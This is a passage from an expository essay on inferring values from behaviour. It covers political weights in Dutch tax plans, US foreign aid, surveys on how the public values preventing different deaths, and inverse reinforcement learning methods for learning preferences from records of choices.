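The pattern in the middle survived when Jacobs and colleagues raised or lowered all the elasticities by half, and it appeared in every type of household they examined. The negative weights at the top, however, disappeared with the lower elasticities and for the main earners in couples, who respond less to taxes. On the Dutch figures, the revenue-maximising top rate is about 57% with the standard elasticities, more than 70% with the lower ones and less than 50% with the higher ones. Whether Dutch politicians wanted to "soak the rich" even if that raised less money, or to raise as much money from them as possible, depends on which figure is right.

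Some of the weights make little sense as anybody's values. The Socialists proposed to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, and their implied weight jumps up just below that income and drops just above it. Taken literally, this would mean the party cared much more about families earning slightly less than €90,000 than about families earning slightly more. The way Labour's plan phased out a tax credit implied a higher weight for people earning over €100,000 than for those earning between €70,000 and €100,000. It seems much more likely that both parties picked convenient places to end a benefit.

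Jacobs and colleagues call their results "political weights" because they doubt that the parties were maximising anyone's idea of social welfare. Most voters have middle incomes, so a party that wants to win has reason to favour them. Dutch parties also have to form coalitions after the election, which discourages plans far from the status quo, and groups that benefit from the existing rules can organise to defend them. Marginal tax rates barely changed between 2001 and 2011, although the country had six governments and five general elections in that time.

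The parties may also have had aims that the model leaves out. A party that thinks work is good for people, apart from the pay, would keep marginal tax rates low for poor workers, and the method would then underestimate how much the party cares about them. A party might tax very high incomes to discourage wasteful competition for status, which would make the weight it gives to the rich look too low.

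The similarity between the parties is therefore weak evidence that they shared values. The method treats each party as if it had designed the whole tax system, but each had only proposed amendments for one term of government. The amendments are better evidence than the parts of the system they left unchanged. The Socialists' proposal to raise benefits suggests that they thought giving an unemployed person another euro was worth more than it cost under the existing rules. If they limited the increase to what coalition partners might accept, they could have valued that euro much more than their plan implies. As with the Air Force's ejection capsule, the proposal gives only a lower bound on the value they placed on it.

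### Foreign aid

Income taxes redistribute within a country, but most of the world's inequality is between countries. Kopczuk and colleagues used a related method to infer from American foreign aid how much weight the United States gives to foreigners.

They began by calculating how much redistribution a government would want if it ignored borders. Their model covered 118 countries with about 93% of the world's population. In one version, each country chose its own flat income tax and paid each resident an equal grant. In the other, a single authority set one tax and one grant for the whole world and counted everyone's welfare equally. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. For the world's consumption, it was 0.69 with separate national taxes and 0.25 with the world tax.

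The world tax had a rate of 62% and paid everyone a grant of $3,112 a year. It cut the average time people spent working by more than half, but the authority still preferred it because the poor gained so much. Under this tax, the United States would have sent $16,432 per resident abroad each year. Its official aid in 1998 was $33 per resident, or 0.10% of national income.

The model already includes the discouraging effect of taxes, so that effect cannot explain why aid is so low. Kopczuk and colleagues considered two other explanations, which they illustrated with a tour of Africa in May 2002 by the singer Bono and US Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill. Bono said Africa needed far more aid, which suggested that rich countries did not care enough. O'Neill argued that waste and corruption had kept much aid from reducing poverty.

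In the model, a government sends aid until the last dollar does as much good, by its own standards, as a dollar spent at home. This condition is

b × s × r = 1,

where b is the weight it puts on a foreigner's well-being relative to a citizen's, s is the share of aid that it expects to reach people, and r is how much more good a dollar does abroad than at home once it arrives. Kopczuk and colleagues calculated r from their model. For Ethiopia, the poorest country in their main comparison, it was about 2,000, so b × s is about 1/2,000, or 0.0005. For India the product was 0.0035, for Poland 0.08, and for the average foreigner 0.16.

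The weight b applies to well-being, while the weights from tax systems apply to dollars. If no aid is wasted, a government that gives the optimal amount values the last dollar it sends to Ethiopia as much as a dollar kept at home. But that dollar does about 2,000 times as much good in Ethiopia, so the government must value a unit of well-being there at 1/2,000 of a unit at home.

The amount of aid determines only the product of b and s. All of these combinations would lead the United States to send Ethiopia the same amount:

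| Share of aid expected to reach people | Weight on an Ethiopian's well-being (American = 1) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.01 |
| 0.05% | 1 |

The first row corresponds to the view that Americans put almost no value on Ethiopians' welfare, and the last to the view that they value it fully but expect nearly all the aid to be lost. More years of data on total aid would not help distinguish between the rows, because they all predict the same total. The top tax rate has the same problem, since either a low weight on the rich or a low estimate of the elasticity can lead to a high tax.

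The last row of the table is hard to believe because it requires a government to expect only $1 in every $2,000 to get through. O'Neill did not claim nearly that much waste. Even a government that expected to lose 95% of the money would still value an Ethiopian's well-being at a hundredth of an American's. Waste could explain part of the gap but, on these assumptions, not most of it.

One of those assumptions is how much more good a dollar does for a poor person than for a rich one. In the model, an average Ethiopian consumes about $100 a year and an average American about $30,000. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, it does 300 times as much good in Ethiopia. If it is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, it does 90,000 times as much. A government that withholds aid must care less about the recipients if the aid would do more good. Kopczuk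 and colleagues tried three degrees of aversion to inequality, and the product for India ranged from 0.0235 with the mildest to 0.0001 with the strongest. With the mildest, a government that expected 5% of its aid to arrive would be giving an Indian's well-being nearly half the weight of an American's.

The calculation therefore attributes the researchers' own view of inequality to the American government, much as Morrall's table attributed his discount rate to OSHA. Some other simplifications point to an even lower weight. The model assumes aid reaches the poor only through the recipient country's general tax system. If donors can send aid directly to the poorest people, each dollar does more good, so the implied weight on those people is lower. The model also leaves out any effect of aid on a country's future growth.

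To distinguish low concern from expected waste, we would need evidence on what officials believed or how they divided aid between countries. If fear of waste held aid back, donors should give more to well-run countries than to badly run ones that are equally poor. Kopczuk and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Alberto Alesina and David Dollar, who found that political and strategic considerations influenced which countries received aid much more than the countries' economic needs or the quality of their policies did. This result suggests that neither Bono's explanation nor O'Neill's describes how donors decide. Some of the $33 per American may have bought military cooperation or diplomatic support, in which case even less of it reflects concern for poor foreigners.

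## Surveys that test whether the public shares the implied values

The record of American aid cannot show whether the government cared little about foreigners or expected most of the money to be wasted. Safety rules are ambiguous in a similar way. If officials spend a hundred times as much to prevent one kind of death as another because the public wants them to, then people who are asked directly should value preventing the first kind about a hundred times as much. Several research teams have surveyed people to test this.

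Most of these surveys asked people to trade lives against other lives, not against money. Suppose someone is indifferent between a programme that prevents 100 deaths from pesticides and an equally expensive one that prevents 200 deaths from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. She then values preventing one pesticide death as much as preventing two radon deaths. A government that shared her view would pay up to twice as much for the last pesticide death it prevents as for the last radon death.

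### Choices between programmes

Mendeloff and Kaplan's *Are Large Differences in “Lifesaving” Costs Justified?* (1989) asked four groups of people to rank eight realistic programmes, each aimed at a different hazard, and then to rate how large the differences in spending per death prevented should be. In every group, the median respondent valued their top programme five to six times as much as their bottom one. But people disagreed about which programme belonged at the top, so the combined ratings barely supported a twofold difference. Actual costs per death prevented often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes 100.

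Disagreement has this effect because opposite preferences cancel out. If half the population values programme A five times as much as B, and the other half values B five times as much as A, everyone wants unequal spending but the population as a whole has no reason to favour either. An analyst who averages the ratios will miss this. The average of 5 and 1/5 is 2.6, so A appears to be worth 2.6 times as much as B, but averaging the ratios of B to A makes B appear to be worth 2.6 times as much as A.

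Subramanian and Cropper (2000), in *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs*, interviewed 1,013 Americans by telephone in 1993. They described an environmental programme and a public-health programme, said that the two cost the same and saved the same number of lives, and asked which would be better for society. They then told each respondent that the rejected programme would save several times as many lives, and asked again. They used the answers to estimate how many lives the public-health programme would have to save for the median respondent to find it as good as an environmental programme that saved 100.

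| Public-health programme | Environmental programme | Chose the environmental programme when lives saved were equal | Lives needed to match 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking education | Industrial air pollution controls | 55% | 159 |
| Colon cancer screening | Drinking water treatment | 54% | 107 |
| Passenger air bags | Car emission controls | 54% | 83 |
| Pneumonia vaccines | Industrial air pollution controls | 63% | 162 |
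| Radon control in homes | Workplace smoking ban | 65% | 206 |
| Radon control in homes | Ban on pesticides on fruit | 72% | 213 |

The ratios in the last column come from a statistical model and are approximate, and the one for air bags contradicts the simple majority. Still, none is much above two. Testing homes for radon and fixing the worst ones cost about $650,000 per life saved, while eliminating pesticide residues often cost tens of millions. At $20 million, eliminating residues costs about 30 times as much per life saved as the radon work, while the median respondent would support a ratio of 2.1.

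People also rated each programme and risk on ten-point scales, so Subramanian and Cropper could estimate which qualities influenced the choices. Seriousness mattered most. A programme had to save about 16% more lives to match one against a risk that people rated 10% more serious. A programme against a risk that seemed 10% easier to avoid had to save only about 3% more lives to be equally preferred. People thought smokers were 1.7 times as much to blame for their exposure as people who breathe polluted air, but blame had no statistically significant effect on which programme they chose. By contrast, Starr had inferred a thousandfold difference between voluntary and involuntary risks from accident records.

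A minority did hold views extreme enough to match the policies. In the first three pairs, between 21% and 30% of those asked kept choosing the environmental programme even when the alternative saved 100 times as many lives. If regulators listened mainly to these people, that could explain very expensive rules. Subramanian and Cropper think a more convincing explanation is that nobody has to compare the two kinds of programme. Legislators vote on taxes for public health and see the cost, but they don't vote on individual environmental rules, whose costs reach the public less visibly, through companies.

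### Age and delay

Agencies might defend unequal costs per life saved by arguing that the public values lives differently depending on people's ages or when they are saved. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) used three telephone polls from 1990 and 1991 to test whether it does. The polls covered about 1,000 households in Maryland, 564 around Washington, D.C., and 1,000 across the country.

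The median respondent thought that saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds. Counting years of life would give a ratio of only about three to one. People treated 40-year-olds almost the same as 20-year-olds. About 40% preferred saving 200 people aged 40 to saving 6,000 people aged 60, although saving the 60-year-olds would add 120,000 years of life and saving the 40-year-olds only 7,600. Older respondents were no less willing than younger ones to favour the young.

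For delay, the researchers asked whether people would rather save 100 lives now or a larger number later, and varied the number.

| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now (median) | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

These answers fall between the two sides of the dispute over the arsenic rule. Over the rule's delay of about 37 years, they would make one life saved now worth between 6 and 11 saved later, compared with 34 at Morrall's discount rate and one without discounting. The rule's cost of $2.8 million per life would then rise to between roughly $17 million and $31 million.

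Even when researchers ask people directly, they still have to separate values from beliefs, although they can at least ask for reasons. Of the respondents in the Washington poll who always chose to save lives now, 31% explained that technology would make it possible to save people in the future. Cropper and colleagues wanted to know how much people valued later lives, but these respondents may have valued those lives fully and expected them to be saved anyway.

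Neither preference helps explain why cancer rules cost more per life saved than accident rules, because cancer rules tend to save older people, often decades later. By the public's own weights, officials should pay less per life for cancer rules.

### Rail crashes, fires and blame

British officials have tried to reflect public feelings about different kinds of death in the values they place on preventing them. In 1994, British Rail adopted two values for preventing a death, according to Jones-Lee and Spackman's *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (2013). It used the road figure of about £715,000 where passengers had a good deal of control, and £2 million, 2.8 times as much, where they had little control or where an accident could kill many people. It based the higher figure on experts' judgments about factors such as dread, blame and lack of control.

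In 1998 the economist Susan Chilton and her colleagues met in small groups with 130 members of the public from four areas of England and Wales. They asked how many deaths on the railways, in house fires or in fires in public places would be as important to prevent as a given number on the roads. Participants valued preventing a death in each of the three settings slightly less than preventing one on the roads, with a ratio of 0.83 for rail.

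Soon afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage. The researchers repeated the study in 2000 with 150 people from the London commuter area, at least 40% of them regular rail users. The ratio rose to 1.00, and to 1.16 among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train. Even after the crash and among frequent rail travellers, the ratio was far below British Rail's 2.8.

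People found rail accidents more dreadful, but Jones-Lee and Spackman suggest that dread had little effect on people's priorities because they also knew that the chance of dying in a train crash was very small. In an earlier study for London Underground, 67% of respondents rejected the idea that a large accident is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

Blame made more difference in a 2006 study for the rail industry, which interviewed 1,033 people at home and surveyed 1,957 online. Compared with a weight of 1 for the death of a responsible adult passenger in an ordinary single-death accident, people gave a weight of 1.18 to a passenger killed in a large collision, 0.41 to an adult trespasser taking a shortcut, and 0.33 to a drunk passenger who fell from a platform. A drunk passenger on a platform is a much clearer case of fault than a child who takes up smoking, which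 may explain the American finding that blame did not matter. Even in the rail study, the highest weight is less than four times the lowest.

### A premium for cancer

Cancer is the main exception to using one value for every death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has valued preventing a cancer death at twice the figure for a road death, and the European Commission has recommended 1.5 times its ordinary figure. An early British survey supported the doubling, since respondents would pay almost twice as much to reduce cancer deaths as to reduce the same number of road deaths.

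McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, asked people to choose between risks of different deaths to separate the effects of several ways a cancer death differs from a sudden one. Illness before death and dread of the disease raised the value of preventing a cancer death, while the delay before symptoms lowered it. Illness accounted for most of the premium. Much of people's apparent horror of cancer in particular may therefore be a reasonable wish to avoid months or years of illness.

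Researchers still disagree about whether a cancer premium exists. *All cancers are not created equal*, which reports a 2019 Czech survey, lists three earlier studies that found a premium and three that found no significant difference. *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population* describes the question as under discussion and notes that regulators normally apply the standard value of a statistical life (VSL). The disagreement is between no premium and a cancer value roughly twice the ordinary one, and none of these findings would support a value tens of times the ordinary one.

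### How much of the spread public values could explain

American rules in force differed in cost per life saved by a factor of around a hundred. A generous calculation might multiply the largest preference for an environmental programme (2.1) by two for cancer and by three for victims who are not to blame. This gives about 13, but it counts some concerns more than once, since people who prefer a pesticide ban may do so partly because they fear cancer or think consumers are blameless. Public values could easily explain a twofold or threefold difference between rules, and in an unusual case a tenfold one, but not a hundredfold difference, at least for the median respondent in these surveys.

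The public does discount, and with the weights from the telephone polls, the gap between Morrall's cancer and accident rules is roughly 13 to 24 times if the typical cancer rule has the same delay as the arsenic rule. That is far more than any cancer premium in the surveys. Without discounting, a roughly twofold gap may remain, which a cancer premium could explain.

Nor can concern about involuntary risks explain why the EPA's decisions implied a higher value for workers.

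### When answers ignore the numbers

These comparisons depend on the quality of the survey answers, which often vary too little with the size of the benefit. In a 1991 British survey on road injuries, interviewers asked what people would pay to reduce their yearly risk of an injury that caused moderate to severe pain and some permanent disability. The average offer was about £102 for a reduction of 4 in 100,000 and about £124 for a reduction of 12 in 100,000.

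Tripling the protection should make it worth about three times as much, because both amounts are small relative to most people's income. The average offer rose by only about 20%. The implied values of preventing one injury are

£102 ÷ (4/100,000) ≈ £2.6 million and £124 ÷ (12/100,000) ≈ £1.0 million.

The researchers could therefore change the public's apparent value by a factor of about 2.5 just by asking about a different reduction in risk. Among people who had ranked death as worse than this injury, 26% would still pay the same to reduce either risk. The average answers also implied that preventing six minor injuries, with full recovery in a few months, was worth more than preventing one death.

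In 1995 and 1996, researchers added group discussions before the interviews and feedback meetings afterwards, in case the insensitivity arose because people didn't understand tiny probabilities. The insensitivity remained. They then replaced the probabilities with a stated number of deaths and injuries that a local road scheme would prevent. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, this made the insensitivity somewhat worse.

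In 1997 the researchers stopped asking people to trade money directly against a risk of death. They asked 167 people how much they would pay to avoid a certain, temporary injury, and how much compensation they would want for suffering it. Then they asked people to imagine choosing between two treatments after an accident. One would leave them with the injury and carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. The other would restore them to health within days but carry a higher risk of death. The researchers looked for the risk at which each person found the two treatments equally good.

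For example, suppose someone's answers about money imply that avoiding the injury is worth £10,000 to her, and she would accept a 2.1% risk of death from the better treatment. She accepts an extra 2% risk of death to escape the injury, which implies that she considers death about 50 times as bad as the injury. Her implied value of preventing a death is therefore about £500,000.

This method requires only questions that people can plausibly imagine facing, but the result depended heavily on a few respondents. The average value was £2.7 million to £3.0 million, depending on how the researchers modelled the usefulness of money. Without the two most extreme respondents it was £1.0 million to £1.3 million, and the median was only about £400,000. The researchers recommended a figure between £0.75 million and £1.25 million, and the government chose the middle of that range, so its figure reflects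 both the public's answers and a judgment about which of them to trust.

Asking people to trade lives against lives avoids money, but their answers can still be insensitive to the numbers involved. In Subramanian and Cropper's survey, the share of people who switched programmes did not rise steadily with the number of extra lives saved. Respondents seemed to notice that one programme saved more lives, but not how many more. Someone who switches as soon as the alternative saves more will appear to care almost equally about both kinds of death, even if she would want it to save ten times as many after thinking about it. Someone who never switches will appear to have an unlimited preference for preventing one kind. Insensitivity can therefore make the typical difference in concern look too small and the extreme differences too large.

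Respondents may also not accept the trade-off they are given. Of the people comparing smoking education with industrial pollution controls, 73% thought the pollution controls would cost more, although the interviewers had said the two programmes cost the same. Many had also considered other benefits, such as cleaner air or less acid rain, so part of their preference for pollution controls was unrelated to the kind of death prevented.

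The result also depends on how researchers combine the answers. In the London Underground study, people valued preventing a death on the Underground 1.51 times as much as preventing one on the roads, based on a simple average of the ratios. The same answers gave a figure of 1.16 with a method that treats opposite preferences symmetrically.

Jones-Lee and Spackman conclude from decades of such work that interviewers should meet respondents in person, explain the questions and check that people have understood them. They distrust telephone surveys, which are the basis of the American results on age, delay and environmental programmes. They became wary of online surveys after one in 2007, in which 240 of 1,098 people rated an injury that involved no hospital visit and healed within a week as worse than one that involved a night in hospital and took longer to heal.

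Despite these faults, the finding that the public wants only modest differences between kinds of death is fairly robust. It appears in American ratings and telephone choices and in British group discussions, and these methods have different weaknesses. The exact ratios are much less reliable.

### When surveys and policies disagree

British Rail's higher value is the best example of a policy that did not match what the public wanted. Experts had guessed how strongly passengers felt about dread and control, and researchers who asked people found that the guess was too high. In 2003 the rail industry dropped the separate value for large accidents and adopted the road figure for all accidents.

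A uniform policy can also misstate public values. After the 2006 study, the researchers recommended valuing the prevention of a death at about 40% of the normal figure if the person was behaving irresponsibly or illegally. The industry kept one value for everyone, apparently because it doubted it could defend the discount legally. Someone who looked only at the policy would conclude that the British think preventing a vandal's death is as important as preventing a commuter's, although most respondents probably did not.

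Age is harder to interpret. Congress barred the EPA from valuing older people's lives at about 60% of younger people's, while the median respondent in the telephone polls valued a 60-year-old at about a seventh of a 20-year-old. Congress may have been responding to an organised group of older voters. The polls may also have exaggerated the difference, because the interviewers described people only by age. Many people could sincerely favour the young when choosing whom to save and still object to an agency valuing their grandmother's life less, and neither view has to be mistaken because they answer different questions.

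People may also have had no settled view until an interviewer asked. Few have had to compare radon with pesticides, or decide what they would pay to reduce a risk by 4 in 100,000, so they may work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Researchers can test for this by checking whether answers stay the same when they change the wording, give people time to discuss the question, or return after a relevant event. Opinions about rail safety passed a test of this kind reasonably well. The share of people who wanted to give rail priority because of large accidents rose only from 20% to 23% after Ladbroke Grove, although the second study used a different sample. The sums people offered for safer roads did not pass, because a threefold change in the benefit hardly affected them. A regulator whose figure differs from those sums has not necessarily departed from the public's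 values, because many of the people interviewed may not have had a value in mind.

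## What learning algorithms can infer from records of behaviour

Economists usually infer values from a few dozen or a few hundred decisions. Machine-learning researchers want to infer them from many more, because nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system, but a system might be able to learn it from what people do. Their main method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, a numerical description of what an agent is trying to achieve, and the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

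Ng and Russell set out the method in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described all the reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour would be the best possible, and derived three algorithms. They thought machines might use the method to learn skills from experts, and scientists might use it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

A machine could also copy behaviour without inferring its purpose. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why that is often not enough. A copy works only while the situation stays the same, but someone who knows the reward function can predict what the agent will do when the situation changes. They compare this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in economic data can break down when government policy changes, because people adapt. An analyst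 who infers a value of life from asbestos bans and uses it to predict decisions on pesticides needs the reward function for the same reason.

### The same calculation in another field

Many of these algorithms assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common version, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to

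e^(β × expected utility),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, this is the formula from the earlier example of a highway agency choosing between two routes. The southern route scored 0.6 more than the northern one, so with β at 1 the agency picks it about 65% of the time. With β at 0 it picks at random, and with β at 5 it picks the southern route 95% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning mainly adds time to this model. It deals with sequences of actions, each of which changes the later options, so an agent may take an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

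As with regulations, many explanations usually fit the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for a reward function that fits the observed behaviour and clearly separates it from alternative behaviour.

In the first section's hypothetical, an agency that picked the middle of three versions of a safety standard valued a life at between $6 million and $30 million. At about $12.9 million, the middle version beats both of the others by the same amount, roughly $34 million, and any other value would narrow one of those margins. An algorithm that looks for the widest margin would therefore report $12.9 million. That precision comes from the algorithm's rule for breaking ties, because nothing the agency did makes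 $12.9 million more likely than $8 million.

### When the agent may be irrational

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is at least roughly good at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts from them.

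Many pairs produce exactly the same actions:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Pursues its reward with ordinary human skill and biases | R |
| Does the reverse of what that planner would do with the same reward | –R |
| Ignores its reward and always does what this person does | Zero everywhere |
| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else |

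The second row describes someone who wants the opposite of what we would naturally suppose and fails completely to get it. The two reversals cancel out, so this person behaves just like the one in the first row in every situation. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in any situation, and the pairs still fit equally well.

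Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function could be the true one, which matters when a machine acts on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so –R is about as simple as R. The pairs in the last two rows do even better on this measure and are close to the simplest explanations available. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and a program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines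 to become one of those two pairs.

A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and across cultures, about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account is longer, but they can't prove it because nobody has formally defined such an account. They do prove their result about the simplest pairs, assuming a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

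They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these cannot come from the observations alone. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Three agencies with the same asbestos record

The EPA's decisions on asbestos fit a threshold of about $49 million per cancer case. Banning asbestos roof coatings, for example, would cost $75.6 million and prevent an estimated 1.9 cases. An agency that accepts this estimate and values a case at $49 million puts the benefit at about $93 million, so it bans the coatings. An agency that values a case at only $4.9 million, but believes the true risk is ten times the official figure, expects to prevent 19 cases and also puts the benefit at about $93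 million. The two agencies agree on every other product too, because multiplying the cases by ten and dividing the value per case by ten leaves the total benefit unchanged.

A third agency might not weigh costs against cancers prevented at all. Its staff believe that the statute requires them to ban 21 of the products and doesn't cover the other ten, and they have no view about what preventing a cancer is worth. A preference for simpler explanations doesn't count against this one either. The shortest description of the record may be "ban anything below $49 million per case, with four exceptions", which fits a clerk applying a cutoff and an official who cares about cancer equally well.

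Almost anyone would accept the assumption needed to rule out an agency that wants more cancer and keeps failing to cause it. But that assumption doesn't distinguish the $49 million agency from the $4.9 million one, because both are reasonable. For public decisions, this ordinary ambiguity is a bigger problem than the strange cases. It also arose with top tax rates, where a low weight on the rich and a low estimate of how strongly they respond to taxes both lead to a high rate.

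The difference matters once someone uses the inferred value for another decision. Suppose an industrial hazard has a death rate that everyone knows, and preventing it costs $20 million per life saved. An agency that values a life at $49 million would act, and one that values a life at $4.9 million would not. The staff who follow the statute would have to look up what it requires.

The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to weigh costs against benefits, which makes the third agency less likely. An algorithm that had only the list of bans would not have this evidence.

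### Modelling ignorance and bias

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to describe the mistakes people are likely to make and infer them together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. An algorithm that assumes people always choose roughly what they want could predict the smoking very well and still get the person's values wrong.

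Their model allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

In one example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The model infers that either her behaviour is very random or she prefers the café but did not foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. Her route fits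 both explanations, so the model assigns a probability to each.

Evans and colleagues also gave the model data on three trips in which one agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that the agent really preferred the café, whereas a model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% said the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence that most people would agree with the model. In the other experiments, people explained the detours by temptation or false beliefs, much as the model did.

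This approach needs a list of possible mistakes and a starting probability for each. Evans and colleagues judged their model by whether it agreed with human observers, so the normative assumptions still come from people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that any list of mistakes will leave out something important. They suggest treating most mistakes as the result of using limited time and mental effort sensibly, which would narrow the kinds of error an algorithm has to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to implement.

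Public bodies' beliefs are occasionally on record. The Dutch parties, for example, had all seen the same official estimates of how people respond to taxes. But there is no such record of how many infections British ministers believed the country had in March 2020, and a whole society doesn't have one set of beliefs.

It can also be unclear what counts as a mistake. In the telephone polls on saving lives now or later, the median respondent thought one life now was worth 3 lives in 10 years, 6 in 25 years or 11 in 50 years. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per year gives exactly those numbers, though it fits less well at 5 and 100 years. The poll answers don't show whether this discounting is impatience or a considered preference. If it is impatience, like Alice's lapse at the doughnut shop, an algorithm should correct for it and count later lives in full. If it is a considered preference,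 a death 37 years away, as under the workplace arsenic rule, counts for about an eighth of a death now.

### Watching the agent in different environments

Cao and colleagues show exactly how much of an agent's reward function remains undetermined when an observer sees the agent in only one environment. Suppose there are 10 situations with 3 possible actions in each, so the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The observer learns the probability of each action in each situation. Because the three probabilities in each situation add up to 1, they provide only 20 independent numbers, leaving 10 undetermined. These 10 correspond to how much the agent values being in each situation, including everything that may follow from it. The observer can choose any values for them and still find a reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

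Observing behaviour in a second environment can provide the missing information. If two agents have the same reward function but discount the future at different rates, or their actions have different consequences, the observer can usually recover the reward function up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision.

Regulation provides a simple parallel. Suppose an agency will spend up to $5 million to prevent a cancer death 20 years from now. It may value a life at $5 million and not discount future deaths, or value a life at about $13 million and discount future deaths at 5% a year. An observer could distinguish these by looking at how much the agency will spend to prevent fatal accidents, which kill people immediately.

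The theorem depends on several conditions that rarely hold for a society. Both records must come from agents with the same reward function. In the American data, much of the evidence on accidents comes from the highway safety agency and much of the evidence on workplace cancer from OSHA, so comparing the hazards also means comparing the agencies. The environments must also differ enough, or small errors in the data become large errors in the answer. Van Houtven and Cropper had similar trouble separating risks to workers from risks to other people, because the same asbestos products tended to endanger both. Finally, the observer must know how the agent's actions change the world and how random its choices are.

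Cao and colleagues also assume that the agents choose well apart from random noise, so their result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. An agent that pursues R acts the same in every environment as one that pursues –R but always chooses the worst action for achieving it.

Under the theorem, there may be no reward function that fits both records. That would mean the records come from agents with different aims or the model of how they decide is wrong. The EPA's decisions on benzene waste and uranium mines might produce this result, because no fixed value per cancer case explains both.

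*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies a simpler problem that is closer to a regulator's. Someone makes a series of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and an observer tries to infer how that person weighs one kind of mistake against another, such as banning a harmless product against allowing a dangerous one. This trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and under some conditions it can be identified even if the decision-maker is not perfectly rational. If every product were obviously deadly or obviously safe, regulators with very different priorities would make the same choices. The asbestos estimate likewise depended mostly on seven borderline products. However, the observer must know what the decision-maker knew, and the EPA's beliefs are disputed.

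### Adding what people say

The most obvious way to reduce this ambiguity is to ask people what they want. If an official told an interviewer "we thought the risk was ten times higher", much of the ambiguity in the asbestos record would disappear. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists the familiar problems with asking, including that people may not answer honestly and that a question's wording can influence the answer.

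Answering a question is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to surveys too. Someone who always acts against their values could also give answers that contradict them. To learn values from a survey, an algorithm has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This normative assumption is mild, but it narrows down people's possible values far more than a preference for simplicity does.

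Surveying a society is easier than changing its environment in controlled ways, but surveys measure quantities poorly. An algorithm could use the survey answers described in the previous section to reject extreme interpretations of the regulatory record, but not to narrow the rest down to a single value.

Systems that learn from both sources may reproduce the conflict between them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) examines whether language models show a similar gap by comparing the principles they state in response to general prompts with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. If they do, a model's account of what it has learned about human values would not reliably predict how it will act on them.

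### Reading preferences from the state of the world

All of these methods need a record of decisions. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to infer preferences without one. They observe that people have usually been living in an environment before a robot arrives, so the environment's condition already reflects what those people want.

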